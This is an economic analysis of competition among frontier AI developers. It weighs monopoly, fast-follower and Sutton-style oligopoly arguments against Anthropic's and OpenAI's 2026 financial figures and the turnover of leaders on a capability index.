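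Fogelson and colleagues treat the error rate per step as roughly proportional to the reducible loss. On that assumption, if the leader's model makes one mistake in 1,000 steps, a model trained with a tenth of the computing power makes about 1.43. Half the time, the leader's model could complete jobs of about 690 steps, and the follower's could complete jobs of about 485. A follower that always kept its budget at a tenth of the leader's would stay about 30% behind in job length, which many customers could probably accept. If the follower's budget never grew, the difference in error rates after ten years would be less than half its peak, yet the leader could complete jobs seven times as long. The third step is therefore more convincing for well-funded followers than for the small entrants people usually have in mind when they discuss low barriers. It also fails where only rank counts, for instance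 if a contract goes to whichever model scores highest.

Prices suggest that many buyers do value the difference. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models, closed models cost 6.2 times as much per token as open ones in October 2026, by Nicolas's calculation, and still took 72% of the spending. He thinks buyers are paying for better capability. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) attributes a similar premium to the cost of switching, which would mean that some customers pay more without getting better work. Either way, open models have not yet stopped the leaders from charging more.

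The essay also argues that user data gives the leader little advantage, because developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning in environments they build themselves.

### Enormous revenue and thin margins

Goldstein and Salib describe a future, which they call plausible rather than likely, in which fast followers keep the AI market competitive. The world economy grows by 10% a year, from about $110 trillion to $672 trillion in 2045. Four AI companies have automated roughly 6% of it, and each takes in $10 trillion a year. Competition holds their profit to about 1% of revenue, as in American grocery stores, so each makes $100 billion a year. That is about what Apple or Google earns now, but tiny relative to an economy of that size. Investors do badly, most of the gains go to everyone else, and wealth inequality may even fall. Goldstein and Salib add that a chip maker with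 market power could take the gains instead.

The scenario usefully separates size from market power, but it leaves unclear which costs are deducted before the 1%. Goldstein and Salib write that the companies can charge little more than the energy and computing cost of running their models. If the 1% is what remains after those costs alone, the four companies together have $400 billion a year for all training and research, and no profit after that. If it is what remains after research too, prices must be well above running costs, so the companies must have some market power. Current figures look more like the second case. Nicolas cites estimates of 65% to 85% for Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers but before research.

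### The case for leaving the market alone

Goldstein and Salib would have governments do "nothing, at least for now", even if the industry turned out to be a natural monopoly. A monopoly normally does harm by raising prices and letting quality slip, but they see prices falling and quality improving. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 when it came out in 2025, and $1.25 for the stronger GPT-5 later that year. They think the innovation from competing developers is worth far more than the duplicated training runs cost.

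They object most to treating AI as a utility, with one approved supplier and regulated prices and quality. A regulator can write a specification for electricity, but leading researchers disagree about how to improve AI, and the only way to find out what works is to let many companies make expensive bets. They also doubt that public money for new entrants would achieve much in an industry where Meta has reportedly offered engineers $100 million, though they would support a state laboratory with a goal that companies ignore. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* similarly argues that predictions of monopoly go beyond the evidence.

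Goldstein and Salib rely on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, for the claim that some market power is good. A firm has little reason to pay for an invention if it expects competitors to copy it at once, or if it has no competitors. Innovation is highest somewhere in between. Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI may already be close to that point, with about four firms earning high profits at the frontier and soon losing them to followers.

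The economics supports Goldstein and Salib less than they suggest. They cite Aghion and Howitt's original model of creative destruction, but the in-between result comes from a 2005 paper, according to the BBVA Foundation. That paper also found that more competition tends to spur firms at the frontier and may discourage those further behind. In the original model, as Noahpinion's *A Nobel for thinking about long-term growth* explains, firms invest less in research when they expect something better to replace their product soon. If followers could copy advances as quickly and cheaply as Goldstein and Salib say, the leaders might stop paying to develop them.

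Aghion himself wants governments to do more. He warned that AI would hold back growth if a few large firms such as Google and Microsoft monopolised it, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Nobel laureates discuss creative destruction and the future of growth at SSE*. INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Our Institutions Keep Up With AI?* reports that a French commission he co-chaired recommended extending the EU's Digital Markets Act to the whole AI supply chain, including foundation models. The commission also warned that too much regulation hurts start-ups more than large firms.

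This disagreement is partly about which market to look at. Goldstein and Salib set aside chips, cloud computing and companies that own several layers at once, which are the main worry for Narechania and Sitaraman and a large one for Aghion. A cloud company that overcharged independent developers could shut out fast followers however cheap training became. Goldstein and Salib's objections to price regulation do not apply to a rule against such overcharging, and they accept that measures meant to increase competition fit their analysis better than a managed monopoly does.

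## The argument that a few firms will go on competing

Developers choose how much to spend on a model, whereas in both preceding arguments, technology sets the cost of a competitive one. In the monopoly argument, that cost is too high for a second firm, and in the fast-follower argument, it keeps falling and becomes small next to demand. If a bigger market makes it worth spending more on quality, however, the cost of competing rises with sales, and the market can grow enormously without making room for more firms.

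The idea is about forty years old. *Natural Oligopolies* (Shaked and Sutton, 1983) shows when a market with products of different quality can hold only a limited number of firms. *Product Differentiation and Industrial Structure* (Shaked and Sutton, 1987) develops the claim that some industries must stay concentrated however large the economy becomes. The book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (Sutton, 1991) gives the best-known version, and *Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry* (Ellickson, 2000) derives it step by step.

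### A given entry cost

Let S be what customers spend in total, N the number of equally good firms, and F the cost of entering, which a firm cannot get back. Each firm decides how much to supply, and the price settles where customers buy all of it. Economists call this Cournot competition. Each firm then sells S/N and keeps a fraction 1/N of that as its margin over serving costs, so it earns S/N² before paying for entry. New firms arrive until

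S/N² = F, which gives N = √(S/F)

If F is $20 billion, a market of $270 billion has room for three firms, and a market ten times as large has room for 11. The number of firms can rise without limit as the market grows, but it rises more slowly than the market because each newcomer takes sales from the others and lowers their margins.

### An entry cost that firms choose

Now suppose firms can also spend on quality, which for an AI developer means longer training runs, more experiments and better researchers. This spending is an endogenous sunk cost, meaning that firms can't recover it and choose to spend more as the market grows. Customers buy the product with the most quality per dollar. The cost of quality rises more and more steeply, at a rate set by γ, so in a large market a product that is 1% better costs about γ% more to develop.

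A firm keeps improving its product until another 1% costs as much as it brings in. The cost of that 1% is γ% of F. The extra profit is 2(N − 1)²/N³ percent of S, because a better product wins a larger share of sales and a wider margin on each sale. The firm therefore stops where

γF = 2S(N − 1)²/N³

Firms still enter until F = S/N². Substituting that for F gives

γS/N² = 2S(N − 1)²/N³

and S cancels, which leaves

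(N − 1)²/N = γ/2

The number of firms no longer depends on the size of the market. For γ = 4, N is 2 + √3, or about 3.7, so at most three firms can cover their costs.

In the $270 billion market, the three firms would each have $90 billion in sales, earn $30 billion above serving costs and spend $20 billion on quality. With a fourth firm, each would earn about $17 billion above those costs but would still find it worthwhile to spend about $19 billion on quality, so all four would lose money. If the market grew tenfold, the three firms would spend $200 billion each, and a fourth would still lose money. With the fixed entry cost, the same growth let eight more firms enter.

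Goldstein and Salib's reassuring calculation that a second training run adds only 2% to the cost of supplying a large market assumes that the run still costs $5 billion after demand has grown a hundredfold. Sutton's model suggests that the leading firms would instead spend more on training as demand grew. Korinek and Vipra left open whether costs or revenue will grow faster. A possible answer from Sutton's model is that they grow together in the long run, because the revenue makes the spending worthwhile.

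The number of AI firms this allows depends on γ, which can be estimated roughly from the scaling laws. Suppose buyers would pay twice as much for a model that can complete jobs twice as long. If errors fall with computing power as steeply as Gundlach and colleagues' formula implies, a model needs about 6.5% more computing power to complete jobs 1% longer, and the limit is about five firms. If buyers instead valued models in inverse proportion to total loss, Kaplan and colleagues' exponent would put γ at 20 and the limit at just under 12 firms. These estimates leave out researchers' pay and better methods, so they show only that "a few" could mean anything from three to a dozen.

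### What the result depends on

Firms in this model never cut prices all the way to the cost of serving. If two firms with equally good products did, the market would end up with a single firm, as in the monopoly argument. Much of the disagreement between the two arguments is therefore about how hard firms compete on price once their AI models are ready. Developers have to book computing capacity well in advance, and one whose chips are already busy gains little from undercutting its rivals. So Cournot competition is a reasonable approximation when capacity is short, but a worse one if the industry has idle chips.

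The theory also supports a minimum level of concentration more firmly than a maximum. Sutton looked for results that hold across many different models, and the one he found is that an industry of this kind cannot break up into many small firms. Monopoly is harder to rule out. The figure of three or four firms comes from one example with identical competitors, and it would change if one firm had a lasting advantage, such as better automated research.

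Quality must also come mainly from fixed spending. A newspaper gets better by hiring reporters, whose salaries do not depend on how many copies it sells, while a restaurant gets better by spending more on every meal. Berry and Waldfogel explain in *Product Quality and Market Size* that markets like newspapers can stay concentrated as they grow, whereas markets like restaurants fragment, because good and mediocre products can coexist at different prices. AI used to look much more like newspapers. Reasoning models have made it somewhat more like restaurants, since part of their quality comes from the computing power used for each request. The more quality depends on that computing power, the less a large training budget protects a firm from competitors.

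### Supermarkets as a test

Sutton tested the theory on food and drink markets, where the spending went on advertising. Ellickson tested it on American supermarkets, which compete by building larger stores with a wider choice of products. He compared cities of different sizes and estimated the lowest combined market share that the four largest firms could have. This minimum stayed above 30% for supermarkets, however large the city was, but fell below 10% for small groceries, which compete mostly on location. The minimum for supermarkets was about the same in 1998 as in 1972, although the leading chains had changed substantially.

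Ellickson also found that supermarkets built larger stores when their competitors' stores were larger. This fits a version of Sutton's model in which better products draw in money that customers would otherwise have spent elsewhere, but not the basic model, in which a firm spends slightly less if its rival spends more. Ellickson thinks this pattern can help distinguish lasting oligopolies from markets heading for a single firm.

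AI developers' budgets have also risen together, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because they might all be reacting to the same cheap capital or growth in demand. Ellickson dealt with this problem by using the size of competitors' stores in other cities, which local conditions should not affect. Frontier developers sell the same models almost everywhere, so there are no separate local markets to compare.

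Customers may do well in a market like this. Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, gave an example with γ = 2. While the market is small, no firm spends on quality, and growth brings more firms and lower prices. Past a certain size, firms begin to outspend one another on quality, and the number of firms gradually falls from about 3.1 towards 2.6. By Ford and Stern's formulas, in a market ten times that size, the price is about 9% higher and quality is about three times as high.

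### What a rival cannot copy

In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj also expect an oligopoly, for reasons that have little to do with γ. They use David Teece's 1986 framework, which has two parts, appropriability and complementary assets. Appropriability is how well an inventor can keep others from using the knowledge behind an invention. Complementary assets are the other things a firm needs to make money from the invention, such as factories, distribution, brand and relationships with customers.

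They think patents do little to protect AI models. Google published the basic design of the transformer, much of the rest may be too abstract to patent, and the patent office is slow. Secrecy works better, partly because engineers learn which settings to try by experience, much as early genetic engineers learned by working beside the pioneers. But secrets get out when people change jobs or files leak. By the end of 2023, 30% of the language models that start-ups and academic groups had introduced were built on Meta's leaked Llama or its direct descendants.

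But the leak did not stop customers from adopting closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that controlling complementary assets matters more than controlling knowledge. They compare AI with synthetic insulin, where Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate more than two decades after key patents expired.

Azoulay and colleagues list six such assets: computing infrastructure, the capacity to serve models to users, safety and governance procedures, benchmarks, non-public training data, and feedback from users. As part of its plans for Llama 3, Meta was assembling 350,000 Nvidia chips, worth about $10 billion at retail prices. Even if it gave the finished model away, it would still own the machines needed to train the next one. Regulation could turn safety procedures into a barrier to entry. Azoulay and colleagues point to Europe's privacy law, after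 which the market for web services became more concentrated. Benchmarks seem the weakest of the six, because outside organisations publish many of the important ones.

In their forecast, a few firms control the foundation models and newcomers build applications on top, as app developers do on smartphones. The forecast has held up better on concentration than on control. Owning a complementary asset such as a data centre protects a firm only if its competitors cannot rent one, and several companies compete to rent them out. Anthropic reached the top in revenue while renting data centres. Control may be tighter further up the supply chain, where Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* describes a concentrated bottleneck in chip production that is likely to last. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the supply chain, therefore argues for measuring concentration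 at each layer.

A firm that owns several layers has other advantages. When one company builds a model and another turns it into a product, each adds its own margin. A single owner can drop the internal fee, which makes it cheaper to adapt the model and use it widely. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this formally, with an existing developer, a company that adapts its model for users, and a rival developer that arrives later. Integration removes the fee, but it also commits the merged firm to its own model, even if the rival's would be cheaper to adapt. In this analysis, integration raises profits and benefits customers if experience with one model makes further work on it much easier, but can leave everyone worse off if that experience helps little.

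Developers that build their models into their own products could help keep the market from narrowing to one leading developer. A company like Google can use its own model in its search engine and office software whether or not customers would choose that model over its rivals, so it has a reason to keep competing after a bad year. This would also make it harder for developers without such products to compete.

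### Different models for different work

Sutton's basic model assumes that all customers agree on which product is better. Economists call this vertical differentiation. With horizontal differentiation, customers have different needs, so at equal prices some would choose one product and some the other.

Firms compete less on price when their products suit different customers, which economists call horizontal differentiation. In the standard two-firm model, each firm charges its cost of serving a unit plus the extra that customers with the strongest preferences would pay for the product that suits them better. Suppose that two models each cost $2 a unit to serve, one is better at programming and the other at legal work, and those customers would pay $3 a unit extra for the right one. Both firms can then charge $5. If they split a market of 1 billion units equally, each has $1.5 billion left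 after serving costs, which is too little to pay for a $5 billion training run. If the market is 10 billion units, each has $15 billion left and can pay for the run.

Customers with several kinds of work may pay for more than one model. Xu and colleagues give the example of the coding tool Cursor, which combines models from several developers. A second supplier can therefore survive even if no customer stops using the first.

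The number of firms is hard to predict from differentiation alone. Shaked and Sutton (1990), in *Multiproduct Firms and Market Structure*, note that models of product differentiation usually allow both a few firms with many products each and many firms with one product each. For AI, the outcome depends largely on whether research that improves a model at one kind of work also improves it at others. A few large developers can cover every niche if a single training run makes a model better at programming, law and medicine together, but specialists have a better chance if each field needs its own expensive research.

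AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* counters that models are largely undifferentiated, with low switching costs, freely adjustable prices and leading labs that raise money in similar ways, all of which would tend to turn models into a commodity. Margins so far suggest otherwise. In Sutton's model, three equal firms keep a third of their revenue after serving costs. Nicolas cites estimates of 65% to 85% for Anthropic, which is more than even two equal firms would keep. Either customers see real differences between models, or something else, such as the trouble of switching, stops them from chasing the lowest price.

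### How the forecast compares with the market

The three views differ most clearly in their predictions for the number of frontier developers as sales grow. The number should fall if the monopoly argument is right and rise if falling costs let followers in. If Sutton is right, it should level off while research spending keeps pace with revenue. His model doesn't predict which firms will lead, but it gives no advantage to having been first, so changes of rank within a small group are much more consistent with it than with a permanent winner.

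Developers have to keep spending on new frontier models. The policy writer Dean Ball argued that they recover a significant part of a model's cost in the few months after its release (quoted in Willison, 2026).

According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026), the number of developers at what it calls the AI Economic Frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and each stayed there for only a few months. The OECD also counted 47 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. Taken alone, these numbers favour the fast-follower view, but the OECD's frontier takes account of price as well as quality, so a cheap model can be on it without being among the best. The industry is also young and may not have reached its limit yet. A better test would be whether the number of firms training the most capable models keeps rising after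 the market has multiplied a few more times.

Free models are a harder problem for this view, because Sutton's firms all have to earn back what they spend. In his model, three equal firms charge 1.5 times the cost of serving. Suppose someone gives away a model that is 90% as good and costs the same to run, and hosting companies sell it at cost. Customers compare quality per dollar, so the three firms could charge at most 1.11 times the cost of serving. In the $270 billion market, each would be left with $9 billion to pay for research that used to cost $20 billion. They would have to cut back, merge or find a way to pull further ahead. A free model that was less than two-thirds as good would not affect their prices.

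The pressure from free models lasts only while somebody funds them. Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope of avoiding an oligopoly was a "rogue" technology giant that released its models to weaken its competitors, and they had Meta in mind. Xu and colleagues' analysis shows why such a policy may not last. In their model, a developer that does not expect to keep its customers publishes everything and charges a high fee while it can. Once customers' experience with its model makes them worth keeping, it publishes less to make it harder for them to switch to a rival. Meta changed course in April 2026, when it introduced Muse Spark without downloadable weights. Chinese developers now do the most to fill the role. By August 2026, developers had published more than 150,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, according to a count by the model-sharing site Hugging Face that Xu and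 colleagues cite. Alibaba also sells the computing power to run Qwen, which gives it a reason to keep funding new versions.

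## What frontier training costs and whether sales cover it

The three arguments differ on whether the cost of staying at the frontier will outgrow sales. For years outsiders could hardly compare the two, because they had only rough estimates of training costs and press reports of revenue. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its accounts in a prospectus, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public.

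### Estimating a single training run

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard estimates for earlier models, using three methods. The first treats chips as equipment that each run partly uses up. Suppose a developer owns 25,000 chips that cost $40,000 each, including servers and cables, and last four years. A 100-day run takes up about 7% of their working life, so it costs about $68 million plus electricity. The second prices the same chip time at cloud rental rates. At $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost $120 million. The third, used for only four models, adds the pay of the development team and the computing used for experiments.

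By the first method, the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. GPT-4 cost roughly $100 million. For models like GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, chips and staff were the biggest expenses, at tens of millions of dollars each, while energy was 2% to 6% of the total. Cottier and colleagues extrapolated from the growth rate and expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, a 14-fold increase every three years. However, better methods can let a developer improve its models without spending so much more on each run.

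The final run is also a small part of what a developer spends. Suppose a company tests 200 ideas at $5 million each, makes two large runs at $300 million each, discards one, and pays its researchers $500 million. The total is $2.1 billion, and the run that produced the model accounts for 14% of it. A competitor that already knew which ideas worked could skip most of the rest. DeepSeek's figure of a little over $5 million for V3 covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. So the cost of a final run gives some indication of what a follower has to pay, but very little of what the leader spent.

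### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic amended its prospectus on November 2 to add third-quarter figures. Auditors have checked the annual accounts, which show revenue of $4.6 billion for 2025, but not the figures for 2026 (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026, *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*). The quarterly revenue below is from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The computing figures for the second and third quarters are from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) and Sacra's *Anthropic*. The first-quarter computing figure is EconoTimes' half-year total minus the second-quarter figure.

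| 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Computing as a share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% | −$0.6 billion |

Press reports of how Anthropic's spending splits between research and serving customers don't match this table. Kahn reported that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of the year. Those add up to $12.1 billion, but the filing's total for all computing and infrastructure in those six months is $8.9 billion.

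The $9.7 billion is most likely the whole research and development budget, including salaries. A company can sort the same costs by purpose (serving, research, selling) or by what it bought (computing, staff, advertising), and the two methods seem to have been mixed up. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) gives part of the breakdown by what was bought: $8.95 billion for computing, $3.15 billion for staff, and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. If the $2.4 billion for serving was all computing, about $6.5 billion of computing remains for research. The other $3.2 billion of the research budget is close to the entire staff bill, so it probably covers researchers' pay and things like data and contractors.

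The ratio of revenue to computing spending supports this reading. Kahn also reported that Anthropic makes more than two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spends on computing. Tully's figures for the second quarter give $2.08. If computing spending for the half-year were $12.1 billion, Anthropic would have made only $1.35 per dollar.

The $6.5 billion is an approximation. It is too low if serving costs include some support staff or payment fees, and too high if Anthropic booked the computing for some free users as marketing. But it is in line with Downing's estimate that less than a third of the computing budget went to customers. This half-year sum would pay for about 65 training runs at GPT-4's price.

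Research computing therefore cost the equivalent of about 40% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and all research and development about 60%. Kahn's growth rate for serving costs implies that they were about $1 billion in the first half of 2025, which leaves $1.3 billion of computing costs for research, more than that period's revenue of $1.2 billion. By the first half of 2026, research computing costs had grown fivefold and revenue fourteenfold.

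The trend reversed in the third quarter, when computing costs rose 77% and revenue rose 47%. Anthropic attributed the operating loss mainly to $5 billion of computing bought at short notice and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations with shares. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that profit before stock pay and donations rose slightly in dollars but fell from 19% of revenue to 15%. Nolan also notes that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue growth between the two quarters.

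### Serving customers costs real money

Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half, or about 15 cents of each dollar of its $16.3 billion revenue. That matches the margin in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Also deducting all its spending on sales, marketing and partnerships lowers the margin to 66%. These two margins are close to the ends of the range that Nicolas cites, so part of the disagreement over Anthropic's margin may be about which costs to count. Strauss and O'Reilly note that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that Anthropic does not disclose what it pays each of them.

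A model has to do computation for every token. The amount of computation per customer is rising, because an agent working on a programming task may call the model many times as it reads files, edits them and runs tests. Anthropic does not publish how many tokens it serves, so outsiders can't work out its cost per token or whether that cost is falling.

The average cost may also understate the cost of serving one more unit when a developer runs short of capacity. Suppose it books enough chips in advance to serve 75 units at $1 each, then has to rent capacity for another 25 at short notice at $2 each. The average cost is $1.25, but each extra unit costs $2. Anthropic said that its short-term computing in the third quarter "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. So at least for now, its cost per unit probably rises when demand exceeds what it planned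 for.

If serving costs rise with volume, one firm is not always cheaper than two, which weakens the monopoly argument. This objection is stronger when one company is short of chips because of its own bad forecast and a competitor has capacity to spare. If chips are scarce for everyone, splitting the customers between two developers doesn't produce more chips, and both still have to pay for research.

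### A railway that needs rebuilding every year

A developer that spends $5 billion on a model and replaces it after a year has to recover the full $5 billion in that year. If a railway company spent the same amount on a line and used it for 50 years, it would need to recover only $100 million a year, leaving aside interest and repairs. The developer therefore needs far more annual revenue to survive, which raises the barrier to entry.

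But it also gives the established firm less protection. A railway's owner can threaten any newcomer with a price war because its track is already built and will last for decades. A developer's finished model gives it the same power only until something better comes along. Then both the developer and its challenger have to pay for a new model. The incumbent still has an advantage, because it keeps its staff, software, unpublished results and income from existing customers, but that advantage is much smaller than an established railway's.

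Training costs recur, which also makes it hard to say whether sales cover them. If Anthropic had done no research in the first half of 2026, it would have made a profit of about $9 billion on the same revenue. It could not have sustained that profit, because customers would have moved to newer models.

A fairer test compares this year's sales with the earlier spending that produced the models on sale. Anthropic spent about $7.4 billion on computing in 2025, for research and customers together, an estimate based on the total for the first nine months and Tully's revenue ratio for the fourth quarter. In the first half of 2026, its revenue exceeded serving costs by $13.9 billion. The comparison leaves out researchers' pay, and some of the models sold in those months also used research from 2026. Even so, the 2025 spending seems to have paid for itself quickly. The operating losses come from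 spending several times as much on the next models.

By some measures Anthropic already covers its costs. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the first nine months, according to Sacra, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable because of its first-half cash flow. Franzen is more cautious, noting that Anthropic attributed the improvement partly to the timing of customer and supplier payments. Strauss and O'Reilly add that $2.4 billion of interest income more than covered the nine-month operating loss of $1.3 billion. But that interest was earned on investors' money, so it doesn't show whether sales of Claude cover the cost of developing it.

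### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and its figures come from leaks and investor documents. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, gives OpenAI's audited 2025 results as the press reported them. Revenue was $13.1 billion and costs were $34 billion, so OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar it took in. About half of the costs went to Microsoft, which is an investor in OpenAI and its largest supplier of computing.

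OpenAI's sales then grew quickly but still did not cover its costs. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue of $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts the operating loss at $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter, even though revenue had risen by around half. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese report based on the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that this loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock pay. Including stock pay, OpenAI spent about $2.35 per dollar of revenue, slightly less than in 2025.

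These figures don't separate research costs from serving costs, and OpenAI has many more non-paying users, so its research share could be higher or lower than Anthropic's. They do show that a developer near the top can be very far from covering its costs. If investors lost patience, the market could shrink in the way Korinek and Vipra describe. Revenue claims also need care. Landymore reports that in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue (a year's sales projected from recent sales) at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before.

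### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Strauss and O'Reilly, who compare it to an airline that leases aircraft. Reports of its total commitments range from $475 billion to almost $900 billion. The October filing left a blank where the figure should have been, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, observed, so people added up the individual contracts and counted different things:

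- Kahn got at least $475 billion for cloud computing alone, and up to $750 billion with leases on chips.
- Tully added up seven infrastructure contracts and got $630 billion, of which Anthropic can't cancel 70%.
- Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion.
- The November amendment gave $895.4 billion, which includes short-term deals, leases that have not begun and contracts signed after September.

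The last figure is the most complete, but it covers almost two decades. According to Sacra's breakdown, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, about $447.5 billion in total before 2031, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The $69.8 billion is slightly more than a year of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The payments due before 2031 average about $105 billion a year. If computing stayed at 55% of revenue, as in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would need average sales of about $190 billion a year, nearly three times its third-quarter rate. Reaching that level would take much slower growth than Anthropic has had so far, but its customers have promised very little of that revenue.

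Some of the contracts are less binding than the total suggests. SpaceX's prospectus, cited by capefearadvisors, shows Anthropic paying $1.25 billion a month for capacity until May 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Others are more binding, including $161 billion of five-year equipment leases with Broadcom. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that Anthropic will account for these leases more like investments, spreading their cost over time, so its future profits won't be fully comparable with those in the table above.

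The commitments could also make a price war worse. If several developers overestimated demand at the same time, they would all be paying for idle chips, and each would gain from more sales even at prices that covered little more than the extra electricity. The developers with the largest fixed payments would be in the most trouble.

### How many firms the sales could pay for

By Goldstein and Salib's figures, training GPT-5 cost a fifth as much as running OpenAI's models for a year. In Anthropic's accounts, research and development cost four times as much as serving customers. If two firms had split Anthropic's customers in the first half of 2026 and each had done as much research as Anthropic did, the combined cost of research and serving would have been 80% higher. Splitting OpenAI's customers the same way would add only 17%, by Goldstein and Salib's figures.

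Current sales would not pay for many such firms. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter. If each spent 15% of revenue on serving and 30% on selling and administration, as Anthropic did in the first half, about $15 billion would be left for research. Anthropic's research probably cost around $9 billion in the quarter, if it took the same share of the computing budget as before and staff costs had not risen much. The two companies' combined sales would therefore support fewer than two research programmes of that size. AI sales at Google and other companies would raise the number somewhat.

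This favours the two positions that expect few firms at the frontier, and growth rates help choose between them. From 2025 to the third quarter of 2026 (annualised), the combined sales of Anthropic and OpenAI grew about sixfold and Anthropic's computing bill about fivefold. OpenAI's sales grew about threefold and its total costs slightly less. Costs and sales have grown at roughly the same rate, as Sutton's model predicts, whereas the monopoly argument requires costs to grow faster. But the period is short, and investors have been paying for much of the increase.

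The fast-follower argument can still hold given these figures if followers don't have to repeat the leaders' research. A second firm that matched Anthropic's models with a tenth of its research budget would have added only 8% to the cost of supplying the same customers.

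## How long a lead in model quality lasts

A developer can charge extra for a new model only until a rival offers one as good. Since early 2024, the leading developers have usually overtaken one another within weeks or a few months. The best open-weight models have taken about three to ten months to match the leading models, depending on the tests used.

### How the main index works

The longest consistent record is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions and tasks. A single benchmark could not cover the whole period, because once every good model gets nearly everything right, the scores no longer separate them. Epoch AI therefore fits a curve to each benchmark that relates a model's general capability to its expected score. In simplified form,

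expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a sets how steeply scores rise. Suppose a is 0.2. On a benchmark of difficulty 150, a model at 150 scores 50% and a model at 158 scores 83%. On an older benchmark of difficulty 130, the same two models score 98% and 99.6%, and look almost identical.

Epoch AI scores models on an arbitrary scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. According to Epoch, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At 14 points a year, one point equals about 26 days of progress.

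### Who has led since 2023

The table shows which firm had the highest-scoring public model. Up to Claude Fable 5, it uses Epoch AI's scores as of September 1, 2026.

| From | Firm in the lead | Leading models | Length of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 11½ months |
| February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 6 weeks |
| April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 10 weeks |
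| June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12 weeks |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 6 months |
| March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 weeks |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 to GPT-5 Pro | 7 months |
| November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 3 weeks |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 months |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | about 3 months |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | about 2 months |
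| November 2026 | Anthropic, then roughly a tie with OpenAI | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | |

Claude Fable 5.2 came out on November 9 and scored 174, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it about a week later. Five points is more than four months of progress at the average rate, but OpenAI caught up quickly because it already had its next model almost ready. So the size of a lead over another leading developer is a poor guide to how long it will last.

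By Epoch AI's count, GPT-4 was the top model for 352 days. The next longest lead was o1's, at 98 days, and the median for the 17 models that followed GPT-4 up to June 2026 was about seven weeks. These figures understate how long firms led, because OpenAI often replaced its own model. By the dates in the table, a firm's median lead between February 2024 and June 2026 was 11 weeks. OpenAI had the top model for 86% of the time from March 2023 to June 2026. Anthropic and Google each passed it twice before June 2026, and OpenAI retook the lead within 12 weeks each time.

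OpenAI's record as the first mover is better than one would expect from the fast-follower argument. But OpenAI had to keep producing better models to achieve it, so the record is not evidence of a first-mover advantage.

### Close calls at the top

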